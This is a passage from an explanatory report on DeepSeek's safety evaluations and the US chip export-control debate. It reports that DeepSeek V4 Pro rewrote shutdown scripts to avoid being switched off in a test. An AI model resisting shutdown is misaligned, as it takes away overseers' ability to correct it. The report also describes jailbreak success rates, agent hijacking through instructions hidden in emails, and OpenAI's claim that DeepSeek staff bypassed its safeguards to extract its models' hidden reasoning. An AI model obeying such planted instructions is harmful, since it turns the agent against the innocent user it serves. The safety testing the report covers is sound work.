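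Other outlets merged the two companies' tests. 9to5Mac's *DeepSeek will help you make a bomb and hack government databases* reported that Adversa had tried 50 jailbreak techniques and that all of them had worked. Salman's *DeepSeek Lacks Filters When Recommending Questionable Tutorials* also credited Adversa with the 50 tests. Both articles quoted Wired's sentence about 50 malicious prompts, so the confusion probably arose because Wired described both companies' work in one article.

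The number had been misdescribed as well as misattributed. Cisco used one automated method on 50 harmful requests, which shows that the weakness extends across many subjects. If 50 separate techniques had all succeeded, that would instead show that R1 had no defence against any known attack. Dyos (2025), in the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, named the right researchers but still described the requests as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts.

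Coverage often omitted results for other models too. Dyos gave the rate for o1-preview, the best performer, but not for Llama. A reader of that article would conclude that R1 was uniquely unsafe, even though Llama, an American model that anyone could download, had failed on 48 of the same 50 requests.

### Later tests of DeepSeek and its competitors

The research group FAR.AI soon showed that the problem extended beyond R1. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that users could easily remove the safeguards from a distilled version of R1 and from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers retrain.

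The most direct government evidence came on 30 September 2025, when NIST, the US standards agency, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version named R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

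CAISI also tested agents, models that use software to carry out tasks. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. For a business, this could be worse than a jailbreak because the victim is an innocent user.

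CAISI sells no security products, but it is not a neutral party. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and such findings were soon used in policy arguments. Still, a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation, and it is much wider than the gap Cisco found between R1 and most American models in January. The tests differ, so the figures don't measure a trend, but CAISI was comparing DeepSeek with newer competitors.

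DeepSeek's next major model had the same weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, a May report for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly but complied with 98% to 100% of such requests under attack. CAISI evaluated the model that spring, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost.

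Closed models still varied widely. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 of them for Cisco and found that single-prompt attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks spread over several turns 8% to 88% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack. This is another reason not to read much into small differences on HarmBench, which uses single prompts.

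In November 2026 the AI safety organization Concordia AI published a fuller assessment of an updated V4 Pro, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment but could not change its findings. Concordia AI found the model substantially safer than its predecessor. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Jailbreaks still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and filters around the model restored 18 to 47 points.

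Even when nobody was attacking the model, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant test cases without the filters, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI advised caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

Downloaded model weights do not include a service's filters, and DeepSeek has begun to take this into account. Under the policy on withholding weights that it published on 3 December 2026, it assesses open-weight releases separately from its website and API. Staff must run tests without the service's filters on any model meant for open release, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

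The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing models. If the new model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release the weights after ordinary safety tests. If it matches or beats that model but falls short of the best closed ones, DeepSeek must do further risk analysis, reduce the risks it finds and get approval from an ethics committee. If it matches or beats the best closed models, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety before any release.

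Liu (2026) describes the committee in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy and product teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. Alibaba and Tencent had recently made similar promises too, announcing limits on the hacking abilities of their advanced models, according to Dellinger.

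The tiers depend on what a model can do compared with its competitors, not on how easily its safeguards fail. Concordia AI judged the updated V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every dangerous area it tested, which would probably put it in the lowest tier despite its weakness against jailbreaks. The thresholds also move, so once another company releases a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release a more dangerous one with less scrutiny than before.

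## Export controls and the argument over an AI race

The United States had been restricting China's supply of advanced chips for more than two years when DeepSeek's R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models. Within days, some commentators concluded that export controls had failed, or had even helped DeepSeek by forcing it to be efficient, while others thought the controls needed more time and better enforcement. Some people also doubted that DeepSeek's engineers were racing America at all.

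### The argument that controls backfired

Two days after the market fall, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Companies with plenty of computing power have little reason to use it carefully. DeepSeek could not keep adding more of the best chips, so its engineers looked for ways to train with fewer. On this argument, once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor, wrote that the US had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

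V3's design gives this some support. Much of DeepSeek's engineering dealt with the slow connections between its H800 chips, so the controls evidently influenced what DeepSeek worked on.

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, answered Zhang in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He pointed out that every leading AI company was already trying to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had been doing so before the controls existed, because fast computing makes money for a trading firm. Nvidia also could not meet demand, so chips it did not sell to China went to other customers, mostly American. Nobody knows how far China would have got with unrestricted chips, and Allen thought it might already have been ahead. This is the best reply, because to say the controls backfired is to say China's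 AI would be weaker without them, and R1 can't show that.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that DeepSeek's efficiency was unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by a factor of about 4 each year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by an amount worth another factor of 2 in cost. A Chinese model that kept up with the trend would then cost an eighth as much to train (4 × 2 = 8) as American models from a year earlier. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $45 million, an eighth is $5.6 million, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure for V3.

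The result depends heavily on the guessed factor of 4. Allen cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms and designs alone cut costs by a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost $7.5 million, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend. Neither calculation leaves a gap so large that only export controls could explain it.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accepted more of the argument. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he told Schneider (2025) that the controls had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely, but added that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". If having fewer chips were an advantage, the US could help its own companies by limiting their access to chips.

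### The argument that controls take time

Allen blamed much of DeepSeek's success on a mistake in the first set of rules. The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could sell a chip with full processing power if it slowed the connections. It made the A100 legal to sell by blowing electrical fuses, which chipmakers normally use to switch off defective parts. Another legal chip, the H800, needed only minor re-engineering. Officials had expected a new chip for China to take years and assumed that Chinese buyers would have to use a 2017 model in the meantime. They knew of the mistake by December 2022 but did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

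On this view, R1 shows what a Chinese company could do with chips bought before the rules took full effect. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) made the same point in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington institute. Winter-Levy thought R1 cast doubt on the most optimistic hope for the controls, that they would stop China from training any first-rate model. But they could still slow the spread of AI through China's economy and army, because serving a model to billions of people takes far more chips than training it. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users soon after R1's release. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had probably run short of computing power.

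Winter-Levy also thought the gap might widen again as American companies installed newer chips that China could not buy. Amodei went further, expecting AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that a company might smuggle tens of thousands, but that hiding $100 billion of trade is much harder than hiding $1 billion. If China could not get the chips, the US and its allies would have such systems to themselves, at least for a time. Amodei said they might then use AI to build better AI and make the lead last. His company would benefit if a competitor had fewer chips.

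The argument from delay is hard to disprove because its supporters can attribute any strong Chinese model to chips that the company obtained before the latest rule. Brookings had already identified two loopholes in January 2025, a black market in chips and renting chips located in other countries. The US did not issue a rule against large-scale renting until November 2026. If every rule leaves a gap that takes a year or more to close, the controls may never have the full effect their supporters expect.

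R1's efficiency is consistent with both arguments, so it can't show which is right. A company short of chips should produce an efficient model if scarcity makes engineers inventive, but also if scarcity only holds the company back, because it will still make the most of the chips it has. The two sides disagree about what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, which nobody could observe, and about what would happen as models grew, which was not yet known when R1 was released.

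It was unclear how short of chips DeepSeek was. Liang said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Amodei, relying on an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, thought it was not much more constrained than American companies. If Amodei was right, R1 is weak evidence for any claim about the effects of a chip shortage.

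### Whether DeepSeek's engineers were racing

Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, looked at what DeepSeek's researchers posted on X after R1's release. They were discussing technical problems with researchers at American companies and seemed proud of R1 as a scientific result. Zhou told the Columbia Journalism Review that Chinese technology companies mostly want to make money, build a reputation and survive fierce competition at home. Many of their founders would like to escape the contest between the US and Chinese governments because it makes it harder to do business in America.

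Posts on X are limited evidence, since people who post there in English are addressing foreign colleagues. Kevin Xu, an investor and former GitHub employee, told ChinaTalk that Chinese engineers who publish their code want Western companies to use it, partly out of national pride. They are used to hearing that Chinese technology must have been copied. Xu warned against generalizing from DeepSeek, because a hedge fund paid for its research and it was under no pressure to earn money.

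The best reply to Zhou is that motives don't determine how a technology will be used. Amodei agreed that DeepSeek's staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers", but worried about the authoritarian government they answer to. Zhou's point is more useful for correcting the idea that China is running one coordinated project. Sheehan drew a related distinction between a race to build the most powerful model and a race to build cheap models that people use. Leading American companies concentrated on the first and Chinese companies mostly on the second. Limits on chips affect both, but being a few months behind matters much less to a company selling a cheap, useful product.

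### What Congress took from Wired

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report backed by the committee's leaders from both parties. It cites Yang's Wired article of 31 January, *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works—and How to Get Around It*, for the finding that DeepSeek censors through both a filter and the model itself. The committee added that the filter erases answers "before they even appear", although users had often watched the app delete text already on the screen.

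The report also cites Cisco's jailbreak test, which Wired had covered, to support a claim that DeepSeek sends users' data to China. The test did not examine that. The report does not mention the exposed database.

The committee's sources on chips and distillation included Reuters, the Wall Street Journal, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis and OpenAI, but not Wired. The committee recommended tighter export controls and a ban on Chinese models on government devices. Wired's finding that a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model remains censored is relevant to the ban, but nothing in the report links Wired's work to the committee's chip proposals.

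Some of the committee's claims went beyond its sources. The report says DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gives the figure as more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses. The report also says Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline in its footnote describes a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

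SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s (a weaker chip made for China) and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. Only the H100 had never been legal to sell in China. High-Flyer had acquired its A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, and companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until the week of the report. The estimate therefore implies that about a sixth of the chips were smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls.

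### US chip rules after R1

American policy alternated between restricting chip sales and allowing them. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20 chips to China. Nvidia expected this to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying and Circumventing Export*. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In September the government extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended that extension for a year from 10 November, according to a notice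 in the Federal Register (2025).

The biggest reversal came in January 2026. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chinese companies could now apply to buy the H200, even though it improves on the H100, which the US had banned in 2022. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the BIS announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Brookings' argument that broad controls cost American companies business.

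The House Select Committee on the CCP objected in a letter to the Commerce Department, saying Nvidia's records showed that the company's support had allowed DeepSeek to improve R1 dramatically. The committee wanted the rules on H200 chips to prevent the Chinese army from benefiting from the chips.

The US then tightened the rules on Chinese companies' operations abroad. On 31 May 2026 the government confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country, a requirement dating from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others, which a rule in force since 19 November restricts. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China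 or other countries under a US arms embargo. Centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The House committee had recommended controls on remote access in April 2025.

The German site KIberblick calculates in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) that the limit for each centre, or group of linked centres, is equivalent to about 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. With 750 such chips, V3's initial training would have taken about five months instead of 54 days. The rule would therefore have slowed V3's development but not prevented it. It matters more for the much larger models that Chinese companies now want to train.

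### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do less to protect an American lead if competitors can copy American models. OpenAI said on 29 January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models. Allen considered the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT. But a model could also have learned the phrase from the web, which was full of ChatGPT's answers by then.

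OpenAI made a more serious accusation in a letter quoted in the House report. It said DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, which o1 normally hid from users, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data. The committee concluded that improper distillation was "highly likely", but it kept the letter on file without publishing the evidence, and OpenAI competes directly with DeepSeek. DeepSeek has denied that R1 owed its abilities to the outputs of American models, and outsiders cannot check either account.

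Outside researchers can check the training method. Brundage mentioned a replication by a Berkeley researcher within days of R1's release, and Allen reported that American universities had reproduced some of the results. Distillation may have saved DeepSeek money, but R1's main technique works without it.

Allen compared the strategic problem to the drug industry, where developing a medicine costs billions and copying it costs little. Patents protect drug companies from copying, but American AI companies have only their terms of service. Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce those terms, so the companies have to block distillation themselves. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) cited statements on distillation that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had issued that February.

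These efforts seem to have had some effect. On 26 November, Reuters reported that one of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors had fallen behind schedule and that another might (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If so, at least one leading Chinese company had come to depend on the outputs of American models.

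### Whether China has fallen behind

The same report is the best evidence so far of what chip controls do. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the November rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. That would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027, according to KIberblick. The sources were anonymous, and people at these companies may have reason to exaggerate the harm, but the forecasts are specific enough to check against the actual release dates.

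Z.AI also gave the other side an example to cite. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Scarcity may well have encouraged that design. But Z.AI still wanted a bigger model, and Moonshot was still renting Nvidia chips abroad almost two years after R1. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that controls leave China better off.

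The claim that the controls have achieved little is harder to dismiss. Estimates of China's lag have not grown since R1:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Miles Brundage | R1 came about two months after o1 |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei | V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older |
| April 2025 | A US AI executive quoted by the House committee | China was about three months behind |
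| December 2026 | Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind |

The estimates use different methods, so they can't show a precise trend. Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, compared benchmark scores of publicly available models, which leaves out models that companies have trained but not released. Still, the widening that Winter-Levy thought possible in January 2025 does not appear in these figures.

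The figures also don't show that China can manage without American chips. The model in Raschka's estimate is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial in developing Kimi K3. China's alternative is to make its own chips. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies would make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Allen took the forecast seriously, but he expected Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, to stay several generations behind for years because it cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.
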